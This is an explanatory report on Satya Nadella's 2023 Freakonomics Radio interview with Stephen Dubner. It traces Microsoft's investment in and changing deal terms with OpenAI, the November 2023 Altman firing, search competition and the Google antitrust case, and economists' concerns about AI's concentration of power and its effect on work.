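# Stephen Dubner's 2023 interview with Satya Nadella on Microsoft, OpenAI and AI

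## The interview and its setting in June 2023

On 21 June 2023 the podcast *Freakonomics Radio* released episode 547, "Satya Nadella's Intelligence Is Not Artificial", in which the host, Stephen Dubner, interviews Satya Nadella, the chief executive of Microsoft. Much of the conversation is about artificial intelligence, including Microsoft's investment in OpenAI, Microsoft's competition with Google in internet search, and the risks of the technology. OpenAI had released the chatbot ChatGPT seven months earlier, and Microsoft was building OpenAI's models into many of its products.

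Dubner is a journalist who co-wrote the *Freakonomics* books, which apply economic reasoning to everyday life. According to Freakonomics Radio (2023), the podcast began in 2010, has an archive of more than 500 episodes and airs weekly on NPR, the US public radio network. Its subjects have included the economics of sleep and the usefulness of wolves. Dubner therefore interviewed Nadella as a generalist rather than a technology reporter, and several of his questions are ones an economics or business interviewer would ask, such as those about market share and who will run Microsoft next.

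Nadella grew up in Hyderabad, India. He joined Microsoft in 1992 and became its third chief executive in 2014, after Bill Gates and Steve Ballmer.

The podcast runs 41 minutes and 37 seconds, according to Freakonomics' page on Jeffrey Sonnenfeld, a scholar of chief executives. A radio version followed on 29 June as episode 44 of the show's twelfth season. It is about nine minutes longer, at 50:30, but the extra time may not be from the Nadella interview, since Freakonomics says the producers made the radio hour from this episode and an older one, "Letting Go".

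The show publishes a full transcript on its website, but the quotations from Nadella here come from two sets of extracts, both from June 2023. *Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella talks A.I. on Freakonomics* (Podcast Reports, 2023), a blog post, contains Dubner's introduction and two questions and answers, on OpenAI and on search. *Satya Nadella bet $13 billion that OpenAI will change business* (Pastis, 2023), an article in *Fortune*, quotes him on poetry and philosophy. Neither includes his answers on TikTok, the board or succession, so for those subjects this report uses material from other occasions, with dates.

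### Microsoft in mid-2023

Dubner presents Nadella as an exception among the heads of big technology firms, most of whom were having a hard time. In the introduction, Dubner describes Gates's Microsoft as a giant of the personal-computer era that tried to crush its rivals. The internet then favoured younger companies such as Google, Facebook and Amazon, which he calls more nimble and more innovative. Amazon's founder, Jeff Bezos, reportedly used to call Microsoft "a country club", presumably meaning that it was comfortable and unhurried.

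Dubner credits Nadella with the recovery, and above all with investing heavily in cloud computing, the business of renting out processing power and storage over the internet. Nadella also made some of the biggest of Microsoft's more than 250 acquisitions, including the professional network LinkedIn and the speech-recognition firm Nuance Communications. He also bought GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code, which later offered Microsoft's first product built on OpenAI's models. A bid for the games company Activision Blizzard was still awaiting regulatory approval when the episode came out, and Microsoft completed the purchase that October.

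By June 2023, Apple was the only company worth more than Microsoft. Podcast Reports says Microsoft was worth more than $2.5 trillion and that its share price had risen nearly 50% since the start of the year. Those figures imply a gain of roughly $800 billion in under six months. Part of the gain reflected a broad rise in technology shares in the first half of 2023, which doesn't quite fit Dubner's description of an industry facing headwinds.

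As Dubner points out, though, Microsoft was in the news because of AI, not its share price. The news was particularly about its $13 billion investment in OpenAI and how quickly it had put OpenAI's technology into its own products.

### Language models, ChatGPT and Bing Chat

The technology behind all of this is the large language model, an AI system that learns from very large amounts of text to predict what comes next. Developers split the text into tokens, which may be whole words or parts of words. During training, the model assigns a probability to every token that could come next, given the ones before it. A training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to slightly raise the probability of the token that actually followed. GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, had 175 billion such numbers. OpenAI did not disclose the figure for its successor, GPT-4, which came out in March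 2023, three months before the interview.

The model writes by repeating the prediction step. It produces probabilities for the next token, the software picks a token and adds it to the text, and the process starts again from the longer text. This is enough to produce essays, translations, answers to questions and working computer code. But no step compares a sentence with the facts, so a model can produce a false statement as fluently as a true one. This is usually called hallucination, and it comes up again below in the discussion of Nadella's own use of the technology.

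ChatGPT, which OpenAI released to the public in November 2022, is a language model that people use through a chat window. It received further training in which people wrote sample answers and rated the model's attempts. The Signal's *'More profound than fire'* (2023) describes it as an application that can answer questions, hold a conversation and write at any length in any style, and shows how quickly such tools spread. By October 2023 there were nearly 500 AI-generated news and information websites, in at least 14 languages, and Amazon was offering thousands of books by AI authors.

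Bing Chat was Microsoft's chatbot. In early February 2023 the company announced that OpenAI's technology would power the next version of its search engine, Bing. Decoder's podcast episode *Microsoft thinks AI can beat Google at search* (2023) mentions a demonstration in which the software drew up a travel itinerary and rewrote code in a different programming language. Nilay Patel introduced the episode from Microsoft's campus a few hours after the event. Microsoft also added a chat window to its web browser, Edge.

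Bing Chat could run web searches and pass the results to the model, so its answers could draw on current pages and link to them. ChatGPT, as OpenAI first released it, relied only on its training data. At the launch, Microsoft argued that search and AI answers would each make up for the other's weaknesses. Nadella went much further, comparing the moment to the arrival of the PC and server and the later arrival of mobile and cloud computing, according to Stratechery's *New Bing, and an Interview with Kevin Scott and Sam Altman*.

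Dubner's introduction blurs the two products a little by presenting Microsoft's push into AI as coming "in the form of ChatGPT". ChatGPT belonged to OpenAI. Microsoft had a large stake in the company and the right to build on its models.

### What Dubner asked

The published descriptions of the episode name nine subjects. The list below begins with the two questions that Podcast Reports printed and groups the rest by theme, so its order may not match the episode's.

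- Dubner asked Nadella to explain the decision to bet on OpenAI, and whether it had upset him that a much smaller outside team had overtaken Microsoft's own researchers.
- He asked how Bing, ChatGPT and Google would divide the search market over the next five and ten years, and how much that mattered to Microsoft's business plan.
- He put to Nadella some of the questions that the economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson had raised in a *New York Times* article about the power of large AI companies, as the MIT Shaping the Future of Work Initiative records.
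- He raised safety and regulation, including what Podcast Reports calls the "doomsday scenario".
- The two talked about how Nadella uses ChatGPT himself.
- Dubner asked about Microsoft's failed attempt to buy TikTok.
- They discussed Nadella's business philosophy of cooperation.
- Dubner brought up the possible conflict in being both chief executive and chair of the board.
- He asked about plans for Nadella's succession.

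Five of the nine topics concern AI, as do both of the exchanges that Podcast Reports printed. Of the four topics advertised in the show's own blurb, only succession is unrelated to AI. These counts don't measure how many minutes each subject took.

Dubner had interviewed Nadella at length once before, in September 2017, for "The Secret Life of a C.E.O.", a series on the working lives of chief executives. The Chicago public radio station WBEZ lists the full recording as its *Extra*. Nadella had just published *Hit Refresh*, a book about changing Microsoft, and descriptions of the interview mention the company's growth and culture, his rise to the top job and his upbringing, but not AI. This probably reflects the theme of the series more than Nadella's interests, because that same month he discussed AI, quantum computing and mixed reality (headsets that lay digital images over the physical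 world) in a talk for Intelligence Squared, which stages public debates and talks. AI was then one of several things he thought were coming, and by 2023 it was the main reason to invite him back.

### TikTok, the board and succession

In 2020, President Donald Trump was threatening to ban the Chinese-owned video app TikTok in the United States on privacy and security grounds, and Microsoft entered talks with TikTok's owner, ByteDance. The deal would have covered the app's operations in the United States, Canada, Australia and New Zealand (GeekWire, 2021), but it fell through the same year. In September 2021, Nadella told the journalist Kara Swisher at the Code Conference in California that it was the strangest thing he had ever worked on. When the conversation turned to further deals, he said he was happy with what he had, according to Gurman (2021) in *Satya Nadella calls Microsoft's bid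 for TikTok the 'strangest thing' he's ever worked on*.

The OpenAI partnership is an example of the cooperation that Nadella and Dubner discussed, since Microsoft chose to rely on OpenAI's models even though it had its own AI research division.

Nadella, already chief executive, also became chair of the board in 2021. A board exists partly to judge the chief executive and, if necessary, replace him. The chair normally leads that work, so a person who holds both posts helps to supervise himself. Defenders reply that combining the posts gives a company one clear leader, and that a senior independent director can lead the board whenever the chief executive's own position is at issue. The question bears on AI only indirectly, but it has some importance when one person's judgement has committed a company to a bet of this size.

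Succession raises the same problem, because choosing the next chief executive is perhaps the board's most important task. Three years later, Nadella still holds both posts. Microsoft's *Watch Satya Nadella on a No Priors x Latent Space crossover special* (2026), a notice about a podcast he recorded after giving the keynote at the company's 2026 developer conference, gives his title as "Chairman & CEO".

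### Rumi and Heidegger

Nadella's favourite use of ChatGPT was translating Rumi, the thirteenth-century Persian poet. As a boy in Hyderabad he had dreamed of reading Rumi in English and Urdu. He told Dubner that ChatGPT gave him the translation "in one shot", and he was most impressed that it "captures the depth of poetry". He attributed this to the model finding meaning in "latent space" that goes beyond the words. The term refers to the long lists of numbers a model uses to represent text internally. Phrases with similar meanings tend to get similar numbers, even in different languages, so a model can translate using something closer to meaning than to dictionary entries. That does not establish that the model grasps a poem's depth, and Nadella's evidence that it does was his own reaction as a reader.

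His other example was Martin Heidegger, the notoriously difficult German philosopher. Nadella remembered his father, then in his forties, struggling with Heidegger, and said he had himself tried "a thousand times and failed". Then somebody recommended one of Heidegger's essays because of all the talk about what AI means for humanity. Nadella concluded that asking ChatGPT or Bing Chat for a summary "is the best way to read Heidegger".

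Pastis objected that ChatGPT still often made things up and presented them as fact, which Nadella had not mentioned, and advised anyone introducing a friend to a foreign poet to stick to an academic translation. The article gives no example of ChatGPT getting Rumi or Heidegger wrong, so this is a general caution and doesn't show that Nadella was misled. It seems to apply more to the philosophy than to the poetry, because a loose translation can still be moving, while a summary is only useful if it is right, and a reader who has given up on the original will struggle to check it.

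*Fortune*'s account of the essay shows that a summary can lose a lot even when no machine is involved. Pastis, who admits to oversimplifying, says Heidegger argues that technology spoils human existence. The essay was probably "The Question Concerning Technology", and that summary covers about half of it. Heidegger warns that modern technology leads people to treat everything, including themselves, as resources to be used. But he also argues that a way out can come from this same danger, once people see it clearly.

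## The bet on OpenAI and what became of it

Dubner's question about the bet on OpenAI was mostly about one meeting. In the version Podcast Reports printed, he said he had read that Microsoft's researchers told Nadella they were "blown away" by OpenAI's language model, and that Nadella was "pretty upset" to hear it. Dubner asked whether this was true.

The story matches an article by Aaron Holmes in The Information, *How Microsoft Swallowed Its Pride to Make a Massive Bet on OpenAI*. In December 2022 Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft Research, was briefing Nadella on tests of the then-unreleased GPT-4. Lee said the researchers thought it showed sparks of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at most intellectual work. Nadella cut him off and demanded to know how OpenAI had overtaken a project that Microsoft's 1,500 researchers had pursued for decades.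 OpenAI had done it with 250 people, he said, so "Why do we have Microsoft Research at all?" Lee gave the quotation on the record while he still ran the division, so Microsoft probably didn't mind the story getting out.

### Nadella's answer

Nadella answered "Yeah" and disputed none of it. He said it was very recent, after GPT-4 existed, and that he was mostly pushing some teams to ask "what did we miss?" That fits the date of the briefing, about six months before the episode. He then talked about the people at Microsoft who "got it" and had bet on OpenAI, which he said had been the idea four years earlier. The next step was to build products. "Models are not products", he said, though they can be part of products. The first serious attempt was GitHub Copilot, which struggled until GPT-3 learned to code.

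So Nadella conceded that his researchers had missed something and that he had told them so. He didn't say whether he was upset. His phrase "pushing some of our teams" is much milder than asking why the research division exists. By the end he had moved from Microsoft's own research to Copilot. Podcast Reports includes no follow-up.

Copilot suggests code while a programmer types. GitHub released a preview in June 2021 and began selling it a year later, about five months before ChatGPT came out. Nadella told Dubner that the coding ability was an "emergent" effect of scale, meaning one that appears as models grow without anyone training for it. He was about half right, because GPT-3 could write simple programs although OpenAI hadn't trained it to. But Copilot ran on Codex, a GPT-3 model that OpenAI had trained further on public code from GitHub. When OpenAI tested both on 164 short programming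 problems in 2021, GPT-3 solved none and Codex solved about 29% on the first try.

This history supports Nadella's remark about models and products fairly well. Copilot needed a capable model, but it also needed integration with code editors and a large store of code, such as the one on GitHub, which Microsoft had bought in 2018.

ChatGPT is a harder case for Nadella, because it was little more than a model with a chat window, and it reached 100 million users within two months. According to text messages GeekWire found in court filings, Altman told Nadella in January 2023 that OpenAI had six million daily users, the most it could handle, and had turned away 50 million people who tried to sign up. Microsoft had access to OpenAI's models but did not build this product. The technology writer M.G. Siegler quotes another publication's report, which likens Microsoft to a company that had the parts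 of the first iPhone and didn't know what to do with them. Siegler himself thinks the big mistake was failing to put Bing in ChatGPT's position. If he is right, Microsoft missed the product as well as the model.

### Why Microsoft invested in 2019

"Four years ago" is accurate, since the companies announced Microsoft's first $1 billion investment in July 2019. Nadella didn't tell Dubner why he had wanted the deal, but documents from two court cases show much of his reasoning: the US government's antitrust case against Google and a lawsuit by Elon Musk. Musk, who co-founded OpenAI, accused the company, its chief executive Sam Altman and Microsoft of turning a charity into a business.

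Microsoft's leaders were slow to see the value of working with OpenAI. The company won OpenAI's cloud business from Amazon in 2016 with about $50 million of computing over three years. In 2017 OpenAI asked for far more, to train a system to beat the best players of the video game Dota 2. The Microsoft executive Jason Zander told Nadella he wouldn't take a huge loss on the deal, and OpenAI went to Google instead. In early 2018 Kevin Scott, Microsoft's chief technology officer, complained that OpenAI treated Microsoft as a mere supplier of chips. Harry Shum, who led AI research, had visited OpenAI and seen no immediate breakthrough.

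Scott had changed his mind by 12 June 2019, when he emailed Nadella and Bill Gates. *Thoughts on OpenAI* (2019) contains that email and Nadella's reply. In it, Scott admits that he had been dismissive while the leading labs were competing at games, but says he became "very, very worried" when he looked at the gap between Google and Microsoft in training language models. His main example was BERT, a Google language model from 2018. The design was public, and the largest version of BERT had only 340 million parameters, the internal numbers of a model. Microsoft still needed about six months to train a copy because its infrastructure wasn't good enough. Google had already had BERT for at least six months, and had used that time to put it into products and start on bigger models. One measure of how well Google Search answered questions had just risen by 10 percentage points.

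Scott concluded that Microsoft was "multiple years behind" in the scale of its machine learning. He thought it had very good people, but that the core teams were small and their ambitions constrained. Nadella replied the same day that the email explained why he wanted "to do this", and copied in Amy Hood, the chief financial officer. Confino (2024) in *Fortune* describes the exchange as anxious and says it ultimately set off Microsoft's investment in AI.

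That month Scott and Hood asked the board to approve the $1 billion. In the memo, which GeekWire describes in its report on his testimony, Scott wrote that Microsoft was "scrambling to replicate" Google's results and that building its own programme without OpenAI would be slow and risky. He also wanted a customer whose demands would show Microsoft what kind of data centres to build, as Google's own AI labs did for Google.

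Gates disagreed. He wanted Microsoft to develop the technology itself, according to Nadella's deposition. Fortune reports that Nadella has since recalled Gates warning that "you're going to burn this billion dollars". By Nadella's account, he and Scott drove the decision because they thought OpenAI's work on large language models was the most promising approach available. In the interview, though, he credited "a lot of people at Microsoft".

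The main omission from Nadella's answer to Dubner is therefore fear of Google. It is also odd that Nadella asked in December 2022 what his researchers had missed, because Scott had told him in 2019. Nadella's own choices had probably widened the gap. GeekWire reported that he called the investment a "one-way door" when he testified in Musk's case in May 2026. Microsoft couldn't afford two supercomputers, one for itself and one for OpenAI, so it had to divert scarce computing power from its own AI teams. The comparison of 250 people with 1,500 leaves out this diversion and the fact that OpenAI's small team was training its models on machines Microsoft had built for it.

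### The $13 billion and the "49 percent stake"

Dubner says in his introduction that Microsoft had invested $13 billion "for a reported 49 percent stake". The $13 billion matches the total of the three rounds disclosed at the trial, which Quartz (2026) lists as $1 billion in 2019, $2 billion in 2021 and $10 billion in 2023. But these were commitments, and Microsoft had probably not paid all of the money by June 2023. Microsoft gave no amount when it announced the last round in January 2023, but a person familiar with the talks told reporters that it was $10 billion over multiple years, according to Fortune (2023).

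The 49% figure is more misleading. It came from press reports on how OpenAI would eventually divide its profits. In December 2023, after British regulators began looking into the partnership, Microsoft said that it owned no portion of OpenAI and was entitled only to a share of profits. Michael Wetter, who works on corporate deals at Microsoft, later testified that Microsoft had "zero voting rights". Dubner did say "reported", and many journalists used the same figure, but a listener would have taken it to mean that Microsoft owned nearly half the company.

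Microsoft still had a good deal of power over OpenAI. OpenAI began as a nonprofit, and in 2019 it set up a "capped-profit" subsidiary, which could take investors' money but limited their returns. Restructuring, merging or dissolving the subsidiary required approval from investors who had together put in most of the money. Microsoft's first $1 billion was 85% of the total, and its share later reached 98%, so it could block any such change alone. Wetter said Microsoft had never refused a request. Musk's lawyers argued that this power amounted to control, but it seems closer to a veto, since Microsoft couldn't appoint OpenAI's directors or tell it what to build.

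Hood wrote in 2019 that the cap on profits was larger than 90% of public companies and called it neither "terribly constraining nor terribly altruistic". In January 2023 Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, projected in a memo to the board that the $13 billion would return $92 billion. That sum would grow by 20% a year from 2025, roughly doubling in four years. Nadella confirmed the figures in court and said the return could as easily have been zero. He told the jury that the investments "worked out well because we took the risk", according to Bloomberg's *Microsoft Targeted $92 Billion Return on Early OpenAI Investment* (2026).

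In private, Nadella had a different worry, that Microsoft would become too dependent on OpenAI. IBM built a successful personal computer in the 1980s but bought its operating system from Microsoft, and Microsoft ended up with most of the power and profit. In April 2022, while preparing to put another $10 billion into OpenAI, Nadella emailed colleagues that he didn't want Microsoft to become IBM and OpenAI to become the next Microsoft. In court he described "taking a massive dependency on OpenAI". When he spoke to Dubner fourteen months after the email, he called the partnership a good bet by clever colleagues and didn't mention the dependency.

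### The firing of Sam Altman, November 2023

Five months after the interview, Microsoft's dependence on OpenAI nearly led to disaster. On Friday 17 November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board fired Altman, saying he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had not consulted Microsoft. Mira Murati, the board's choice for interim chief executive, phoned Nadella and Scott 10 to 15 minutes before Altman heard he was fired.

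Nadella's public response was calm. In *A statement from Microsoft Chairman and CEO Satya Nadella* (2023), he said that Microsoft had "full access to everything we need" and remained committed to "Mira and the team". Privately, Microsoft spent Saturday setting up a subsidiary, Microsoft RAI Inc., that could employ Altman and anyone who followed him. It estimated that hiring OpenAI's staff would cost about $25 billion. On Sunday night Nadella announced that Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, would lead a new research team at Microsoft. He later testified that he had not wanted this, but that the worst outcome would have been for the staff to leave for a competitor.

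By Tuesday Altman was negotiating his return and texting Nadella, Scott and Smith about who should sit on a new board. Nadella rejected Diane Greene, a former head of Google's cloud business, and Bing Gordon, a former Amazon director. He explained in court that both had ties to Microsoft's competitors. Altman returned that Tuesday night, and Sue Desmond-Hellmann, whom Nadella had suggested, joined the board later.

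GeekWire describes Nadella's role in this as close to a "shadow veto". Nadella said in his defence that Altman and others at OpenAI had asked for his opinion and that the board could have ignored it. The board was formally free to do so, but his advice would have been hard to ignore because many of OpenAI's employees were threatening to resign and he had just offered their leaders jobs.

Nadella told the court that Sam Altman's firing was "amateur city", according to People Matters' *Nadella defends Microsoft-OpenAI partnership in Musk v Altman courtroom showdown*. After the firing, Microsoft took a non-voting observer seat on OpenAI's new board. It gave up the seat in July 2024, while regulators in Europe and the United States were questioning its influence, as Fortune (2024) reported. Four people told The New York Times that Nadella had been willing to invest billions more before the firing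 but reconsidered afterwards (*Microsoft and OpenAI’s Close Partnership Shows Signs of Fraying*).

### The new terms of 2025 and 2026

OpenAI wanted to replace the capped-profit company with an ordinary one that could raise more money, and it needed Microsoft's approval. A large investment led by the Japanese firm SoftBank depended on finishing the change by the end of 2025. Morgan Stanley, working for Microsoft, valued OpenAI at $122 billion to $177 billion, while Goldman Sachs, working for OpenAI, valued it at $353 billion. A preliminary agreement in September gave Microsoft a 32.5% stake, which the SoftBank round diluted to about 27% by the time the deal closed on 28 October 2025. At the $500 billion value the deal implied for OpenAI, Microsoft's stake was worth about $135 billion.

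The companies revised the terms again on 27 April 2026. Microsoft published the main points in *The next phase of the Microsoft-OpenAI partnership*.

| | Before October 2025 | From October 2025 | From April 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft's interest | Capped share of profits, no votes | About 27% of the shares, no cap | Remains a major shareholder |
| Right to use OpenAI's technology | Exclusive | Runs through 2032 | Runs through 2032, no longer exclusive |
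| If OpenAI reaches AGI | OpenAI's board could declare it and cut Microsoft off from later models | An independent panel must confirm it, and Microsoft keeps its rights through 2032 | No AGI clause |
| Cloud computing | Microsoft had first refusal on new work | No first refusal, but OpenAI commits to buy $250 billion of Microsoft's cloud services | OpenAI can sell on any cloud, with Microsoft's normally first |
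| Revenue sharing | Payments in both directions | OpenAI pays until the panel confirms AGI | Microsoft pays nothing, and OpenAI pays through 2030 up to a fixed total |

The AGI clause was the strangest part of the original deal. It let OpenAI's board end Microsoft's access to future products by declaring that AGI, a loosely defined technology, had arrived. As models improved, such a declaration seemed less remote, and Microsoft had good reason to want the clause removed.

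OpenAI wanted other suppliers. Six days after the October deal, it signed a $38 billion agreement with Amazon's cloud business. In February 2026, Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI and would distribute OpenAI's platform for AI agents. Microsoft "made some noises" about disputing that arrangement but didn't sue, according to Directions on Microsoft (2026). The April terms settled the matter in OpenAI's favour.

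In June 2026, Kevin Roose and Casey Newton interviewed Nadella on the *New York Times* podcast *Hard Fork*, in the episode *Satya Nadella on Microsoft's OpenAI Deal, Xbox's Reset and the A.I. Economy*, and asked him what Microsoft got. He answered that Microsoft was a shareholder, that OpenAI was a large customer, that Microsoft had OpenAI's technology until 2032, and that it was free to build its own. Almost all of this was already true in October 2025. The real gains in April 2026 were financial, and he did not mention them. Microsoft stopped paying OpenAI a share of revenue, and the payments it receives from OpenAI no longer depend on whether anyone declares AGI. Those payments are capped at $38 billion, according to a report by The Information that GeekWire cites.

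How well the bet has paid off is still unclear. Wetter testified that Microsoft's total spending related to OpenAI, including data centres and hosting, would pass $100 billion by June 2026. Direct revenue from the partnership was about $9.5 billion up to March 2025. The Information's broader count, which includes server rentals and Copilot sales, exceeds $30 billion for 2023 to 2025. Most of the gain so far is in Microsoft's OpenAI shares. The Next Web's *Nadella feared Microsoft would become ‘the next IBM’* gives OpenAI's valuation as $852 billion, at which Microsoft's 27% stake would be worth about $230 billion. Musk's lawsuit no longer threatens that stake. According to Fortune (2026), the jury found on 18 May 2026 that he had sued too late, and the court also dismissed the claim against Microsoft.

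### Microsoft's own models, and Anthropic's

At its developer conference in June 2026, Microsoft released seven of its own models, called MAI. Nadella told Ben Thompson, in Stratechery's *An Interview with Microsoft CEO Satya Nadella About Finding Core Competencies*, that the company had built them from scratch, without distillation (training one model on the output of another). He added that Microsoft does use OpenAI's technology at the end of the process to improve performance. The models are therefore not fully independent of OpenAI, and Microsoft has until 2032 to end that dependence.

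Microsoft also buys from Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival. In September 2025, Microsoft began adding Anthropic's Claude models to Microsoft 365 Copilot, the assistant in its office software, GeekWire reported. Thompson could find no documentation for running a newer product, Copilot Cowork, on models from any other company. In a July 2026 blog post that Nolan (2026) describes, Nadella nonetheless warned companies about relying on either OpenAI or Anthropic.

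Nadella may well believe that "models are not products", as he told Dubner, but Microsoft also earns more if it is true. ProMarket, a publication on competition and economics, explains Microsoft's position with an old business strategy called commoditizing your complement. A complement is something customers buy alongside your product, as drivers buy fuel for a car. If customers can easily swap one model for another, models get cheaper and people have more to spend on the software and cloud services Microsoft sells. Nadella has since become less dismissive of models. He told Thompson that he first thought of them as a simple service that software calls on, then as something like databases, and now thinks "they're really more than that".

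Thompson also asked a version of Dubner's question, whether Microsoft had handed too much to OpenAI and been "lulled to sleep". Nadella replied that there was now a lot more competition, that starting with OpenAI had been great, and that Microsoft was competing in 2026 with companies he wouldn't have heard of in 2018. As he had with Dubner, he defended the original bet and didn't say what Microsoft's own researchers had lost because of it.

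## Competition with Google and who gains from AI

Dubner said that Google still handled about 90% of online searches worldwide, although it was now trying to catch up with Microsoft in AI. He asked how Bing and ChatGPT would change shares of the search market over five and ten years, and how much this mattered to Microsoft's business.

Nadella first discussed Microsoft's products other than search. He called AI "a very general purpose technology", economists' term for a technology that spreads through most of the economy, as electricity did. Microsoft was putting "reasoning engines" into all its software, including its office programs and Dynamics 365, which companies use to manage sales and accounts. In search, he said, Google was ahead "by a country mile", benefited from users' habits, and controlled the default search engine on Android phones, iPhones and the Chrome browser. But he argued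 that a change in the game puts everything "up for grabs again to some degree", and that users would decide.

This was a fair description of Google's position, but it wasn't a forecast. Nadella gave no market share for any company or year, and he didn't say what search was worth to Microsoft. Podcast Reports includes no follow-up. At the launch of the new Bing in February 2023, Phil Ockenden, a Microsoft finance executive, had said that each percentage point of the search advertising market would be worth $2 billion in revenue. Microsoft's total revenue was about $212 billion in the year to June 2023, so ten points would have added only about a tenth to it.

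Nadella had sounded bolder at that launch. He told The Verge that it was about "rethinking the largest software category there is", as Fortune (2023) reported, and he wanted people to know that Microsoft had made Google dance.

### Search since 2023

Bing has gained very little market share. StatCounter, which estimates shares from visits to a large sample of websites, put Google at roughly 93% of the world search market in mid-2023 and Bing at just under 3%. By late 2025, Google had about 90% and Bing about 4%. Microsoft's revenue from search and news advertising rose from about $12 billion in fiscal 2023 to nearly $14 billion in fiscal 2025, about what Ockenden's rule implies for one extra point of market share.

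Nadella was probably right to steer Dubner towards the other products. By February 2025, Microsoft's AI business was bringing in $13 billion a year, about as much as its search advertising, and was growing much faster.

StatCounter's figures also leave out the biggest change, people asking ChatGPT questions instead of Google, because they only compare search engines with one another. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users by October 2025. In May 2025 the Apple executive Eddy Cue testified that searches in Apple's Safari browser had fallen in April for the first time, and he blamed AI. Google replied that its total number of searches was still growing. So AI did reopen competition in search, as Nadella had said it might, but Google's main challenger was OpenAI rather than Bing.

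### Defaults and the case against Google

Nadella was much more pessimistic on 2 October 2023, when he testified for the US government in its antitrust case over Google's search business. He said that people get up, brush their teeth and search on Google, and he called the idea that they freely choose a search engine "bogus". Google owns Android and Chrome, but it has to pay Apple to be the default on iPhones. Nadella said he had been prepared to lose up to $15 billion a year to take Google's place there, and even to hide the Bing brand.

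Nadella also feared that AI would widen Google's lead, because Google could use its profits to buy exclusive rights to publishers' content and train better models on it. He attributed his boasts at the Bing launch to the exuberance of someone with 3% of the market who might get to 3.5%. The 3.5% figure was the closest he came to giving the forecast Dubner had asked for, and it was slightly too low.

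Each account suited Nadella's purpose at the time. In February he was promoting Bing, and in October he was helping the government argue that Google was too strong. The two accounts don't quite contradict each other, because he had told Dubner that defaults matter, but a listener would have come away thinking that a better product could overcome them.

Google argued that people use its search engine because it is better. Cue supported this at the trial, testifying that there was no price at which Apple would have chosen Bing. But Bing handled about 80% of searches in Microsoft's Edge browser, where it is the default, compared with about 6% in the United States as a whole, which suggests that defaults matter too. Some of the gap is probably because Edge attracts people who like Microsoft's products, but it is too large for that to explain all of it. On 5 August 2024 Judge Amit Mehta ruled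 that Google, which had paid $26.3 billion for default placement in 2021 alone, had illegally maintained a monopoly.

The remedies Mehta ordered in September 2025 were milder than the government wanted. Google didn't have to sell Chrome and could keep paying to be the default search engine, but it could no longer make those deals exclusive, and it had to share some of its search data with competitors. Mehta later limited default contracts to one year. Generative AI, which Nadella had welcomed as an opening for Microsoft, helped Google avoid a harsher penalty. Mehta wrote that it had changed the course of the case because AI companies now threatened Google in a way that older search engines had not.

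Both sides appealed. The federal government asked the appeals court to uphold the monopoly finding but stop Google from sharing advertising revenue with Apple and others, according to MediaPost's *Google Search Remedies Too Weak, Feds Tell Appeals Court* (2026). State governments want to ban Google from paying for defaults at all, arguing that it could otherwise use the proceeds of its past misconduct to buy future defaults, according to Law360's *States Ask DC Circ. To Ban Google From Paying To Be Default*. Google wants the court to throw out the verdict. MediaPost's *Google Pushes Court To Reverse Search Monopoly Verdict* (2026) quotes its argument that "competition on the merits never violates the antitrust laws". Law360's *DOJ, Google Want DC Circ. 'Priority' For Search Appeal* reported that the two sides jointly asked for a hearing as early as 9 December 2026.

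### Acemoglu and Johnson's challenge

Dubner's questions about the power of AI companies came from "Big Tech Is Bad. Big A.I. Will Be Worse," an article by the MIT economists Daron Acemoglu and Simon Johnson. *The New York Times* published it on 9 June 2023, twelve days before the episode. Dubner also mentioned their new book, *Power and Progress*. Acemoglu and Johnson later shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics.

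In their article, Acemoglu and Johnson complained that Microsoft and Google had taken a large lead in shaping AI. They think that when a few people control information, they tend to use it for their own political and economic advantage. Competition between the two companies doesn't remove the danger, because both may want the same kind of technology. Johnson has since been more explicit about the politics. In *Tech's Winner-Take-All Trap* (2025), published in the International Monetary Fund's magazine F&D, he warns that the extractive nature of big technology companies could fuel populism and threaten democracy.

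The other half of their case is about work. In the book, Johnson and Acemoglu blame much of the rise in American inequality on "the new social bias of technology", as quoted in EconoFact's *The Social Bias of Technological Change* (2023). Many economists have assumed that when technology makes firms more productive, they want more workers and wages rise. Acemoglu's research with Pascual Restrepo breaks this down by task. Automation moves a task from people to machines, which reduces the demand for labour. It also cuts costs, so the firm may sell more and need more people for the remaining tasks. Technology may also create new tasks for people. Wages fall when the first effect outweighs the other two.

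That can easily happen when a machine is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. Suppose software takes over the work of 100 clerks and saves the company 5% on it. Prices hardly fall, so demand hardly grows, but the company no longer needs the 100 clerks for that work.

Acemoglu doesn't object to automation as such. In an interview with Social Science Bites, he points out that it was rapid in the three decades after the Second World War, when wages were growing strongly. Weavers fared worse in the early nineteenth century because power looms took their jobs and no other new technology offered them comparable ones. In *The Key to Making AI a Benefit, Not a Hazard*, he and Johnson write that a good outcome requires technology to create new tasks as well as automate old ones, and workers to have enough power to share in the gains.

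One remedy proposed in *Power and Progress* is breaking up the largest technology companies. US agencies have failed in all three of their recent attempts to do this in court, the latest against Google's advertising business, according to Law360's *Keeping Google Ad Tech Biz Intact 'Not A Close Call'*.

Podcast Reports printed neither Dubner's questions on this subject nor Nadella's replies. A month earlier, Nadella had told CNBC that AI could cause "real displacement" of jobs, as OnMSFT's *AI could cause 'real displacement' of human jobs, says Satya Nadella* (2023) reported. Microsoft nevertheless insisted that month that AI would make workers better, not obsolete, although some bosses were already planning replacements, Bove (2023) wrote in *Fortune*. Microsoft based this partly on its survey of 31,000 people in 31 countries. Business leaders were about twice as likely to want AI for raising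 productivity as for cutting staff, but 49% of people were worried that AI would replace their jobs. The two findings are compatible, because a firm that gets more from each employee may later decide it needs fewer of them.

### Ten percent growth and a couple of winners

Nadella gave a much fuller answer on concentration in *Satya Nadella*, a February 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. He said he didn't see one company winning everything in AI models. He said competing against Oracle and IBM had taught him that corporate customers insist on several suppliers, so he hadn't believed investors who told him that Amazon had already won cloud computing. He also expected open-source models to limit what the owners of closed ones could charge, and governments to act if AI became as powerful as people claimed. He admitted that consumer markets were different and that ChatGPT might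 keep its lead there.

Patel objected that a company whose AI helped build better AI could entrench its advantage. Nadella replied that models also need storage, ordinary computing and data centres, and that running these at scale takes know-how that is hard to copy.

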